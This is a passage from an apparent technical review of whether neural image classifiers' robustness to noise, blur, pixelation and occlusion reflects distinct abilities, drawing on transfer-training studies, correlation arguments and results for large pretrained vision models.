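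If these are separate kinds of robustness, protection against one corruption should carry over to others that require the same ability, and much less to those that require a different one. The evidence for this is uneven.

**Ignoring disturbed pixels** has the strongest evidence for being a single ability. In Lopes and colleagues' networks, training on Gaussian noise protected just as well against impulse noise, and the internal-noise experiments found the same pairing. In Malik and colleagues' comparison of 16 networks, the networks ranked in much the same order when single pixels were blacked out as when noise was added.

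Deciding from partial evidence is clearly a separate ability from ignoring disturbed pixels. Obstruction had no overlap with any ImageNet-C corruption, and ANT and DeepAugment made performance on obstruction worse. Whether all occluders require the same ability is less clear. Across the five ResNet-50s in the overlap study, errors on border and obstruction had a correlation of about 0.95, while the correlation between obstruction and the noise, blur and pixelation group was about −0.7. With five networks, these correlations are only suggestive, and differences in clean accuracy could explain the one between border and obstruction. The evidence linking patches and stripes is weaker still, because none of these studies trained on one and tested on the other. Stripes also add a regular false texture, so handling them may require some ability to ignore disturbances.

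**Recognising from coarse shape** is the hardest to separate from robustness to noise. The overlapping scores put noise and pixelation in the same group, which is evidence against treating them as different kinds. However, Gaussian training reduced pixelation errors by only 3%, and the networks' rankings under noise and pixelation were unrelated in Malik and colleagues' comparison. A reasonable reading is that depending less on fine detail helps a model with both but isn't enough for either. The model must also reject the false detail that noise adds and find enough information in what remains at low resolution.

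Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, imitated human peripheral vision by training networks on images that were blurred and had weaker colours away from a chosen point. These networks were up to 25 percentage points more accurate on altered images than ordinary networks. But the method also adds Gaussian noise and processes the test images in the same way as the training images, so the gain can't be credited to coarse shape alone.

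### Does training teach only the trained corruption?

The argument assumes that a network trained on noise learns a general ability to ignore noise, but the network may instead learn the particular look of its training images. In that case, a lack of protection against another corruption would be weak evidence that the two corruptions require different abilities, because training on one might not protect against the other even if both required the same ability.

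In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 classes. Each network was far more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) was close to the chance level of 6% on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people.

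Training on many distortions did not make networks robust to a type of noise left out of training. Two networks each trained on all of the distortions except one of two types of noise, and they classified only 11% to 14% of images with the omitted noise correctly. A network trained on that noise classified more than 70% correctly.

This conflicts with the finding that training on Gaussian noise helps with impulse noise. The strength of the corruption may explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues converted images to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so little of the picture stood out from the noise. Lopes and colleagues used mild noise on full-colour images. A network may learn a general tolerance of mild noise but need strategies specific to each type of noise when the image is almost hidden.

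Robustness to one kind of occlusion also does not always carry over to another. CutMix helped ResNeXt-50 with patterned boxes but not with black boxes or real occluders. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on geometric overlays, its robustness carried over to new shapes but not to new colours.

So a single overlapping score of 0 is weak evidence. It is more informative that, in the same experiments, training on noise carries over to other noises but not to squares. Narrow learning alone can't explain that difference. Researchers have not yet shown that training on one occluder carries over as broadly to others, and "deciding from partial evidence" may be several skills, each tied to particular occluders.

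### How clean accuracy fits in

Another objection comes from IRUO, the test with real occluders, where clean accuracy predicted most of the differences in accuracy on covered objects. If classifiers that do better on clean images also do better on all other images, it may seem unnecessary to assume a separate ability to handle occlusion.

The two results answer different questions. Suppose that a model's accuracy on each corruption is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all corruptions, and a specific part, which is independent for each. If the general part has variance G across a group of models and each specific part has variance S, the correlation between accuracies on two corruptions is

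G / (G + S)

The models in IRUO range widely in clean accuracy. If their general parts have a standard deviation of 7 points and their specific parts one of 2 points, the correlation is 49/53, or 0.92. Among several copies of ResNet-50 with different training but nearly the same clean accuracy, the general parts might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. If that of the specific parts is still 2, the correlation is 1/5, or 0.20. The specific parts vary equally in both cases, but they have little effect on the correlation in the first because the models differ so much in general quality.

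Targeted training can make robustness to one corruption negatively correlated with robustness to another, as with the ResNet-50s that improved on noise but got worse on obstruction. A tester can therefore expect a model that is better overall to do better on covered objects, but can't assume the same of a model that has only learned to handle noise.

Laugros and colleagues used accuracy drops to compare their 21 models. This removes part of the general component, which helps explain why their correlations between categories were so low.

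### When the mask itself causes the errors

A model may also fail on masked images because of missingness bias, in which case it might be able to use partial evidence without the test revealing it. Noise training would then fail to help because it doesn't teach a network to treat a black square as missing information.

This bias is a serious problem for conclusions from PatchDrop but a smaller one for the obstruction test. Obstruction uses one large square, for which the bias is weaker, and its fill value varies from image to image. The ordinary ResNet-50 also had a lower corruption error under obstruction (63) than on noise, blur and pixelation (81).

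The bias could still inflate the gain from training on squares, which is in the denominator of the overlapping score. A network that has learned to ignore a uniform square gains accuracy even if it gets no better at using the visible part of the object. This would make noise training's share of the gain look smaller, but it can't make a real benefit look like zero or harm. Training on one kind of fill and testing on another, such as pieces of other photographs, would separate the two effects.

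### Evidence from large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized convolutional networks. Researchers don't yet seem to have computed overlapping scores for large pretrained models, but several newer studies are relevant to the question.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on ImageNet-C, semi-transparent geometric overlays and other alterations. The next table compares four CLIP vision transformers of the same size trained on different image collections. It gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, so lower is better.

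| Training data or version | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Circles, 20% opacity | Circles, 55% opacity | Dense hexagons, 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 52% | 23% | 83% | 69% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 46% | 19% | 77% | 73% |
| DFN, 2 billion images | 42% | 15% | 88% | 79% |
| EVA-02, 2 billion images | 30% | 12% | 70% | 62% |

The DFN model did better than both MetaCLIP models on ImageNet-C and under faint circles, but worse under the stronger overlays. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest, but didn't check, that the filter used to select DFN's images removed many pictures of partly hidden objects. EVA-02, by contrast, did best in every column.

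Size seems to contribute to this general advantage. In a fit to all 36 models, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average failure rate by about 12.5 points, compared with 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in training data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average, 10.3%.

Clean accuracy predicted robustness to the overlays only moderately well. Across all 36 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published results is about 0.6 for both families of overlay. ResNet-50 and a supervised ViT-B/16 had almost the same clean accuracy (80.0% and 80.3%), but with the circles added, ResNet-50 lost on average 80% of its correct answers and ViT-B/16 lost only 46%. Clean accuracy predicted robustness to real occlusion in IRUO much better, perhaps because the overlays add patterns that some models handle especially badly.

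*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises two further tests. One used 14 corruptions and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness in vision-language models. The other compared 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions and found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the image encoder's architecture. Both suggest that specific strengths and weaknesses persist in larger models, though neither involved training on one corruption and testing on another.

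The redesigned ResNets in *ODF-Net* repeat part of the earlier pattern. Accuracy improved most on noise and blur and hardly changed on brightness. The unmodified network was better on fog in three of four comparisons. The groups don't hold in every case, since accuracy on impulse noise fell in one comparison.

With fine-tuning, the overlapping score for a large model would take fairly little compute. Five copies, one trained on clean images and one on each of the four corruptions, give all six pairwise scores, and three training seeds bring the total to 15 copies. Large models have often already been trained on noisy, blurred and compressed images, so further training on those corruptions may add little. The shares would then have small denominators, so the tester would need severities high enough to leave a clear gap between the clean-trained copy and the copies trained on corruptions.
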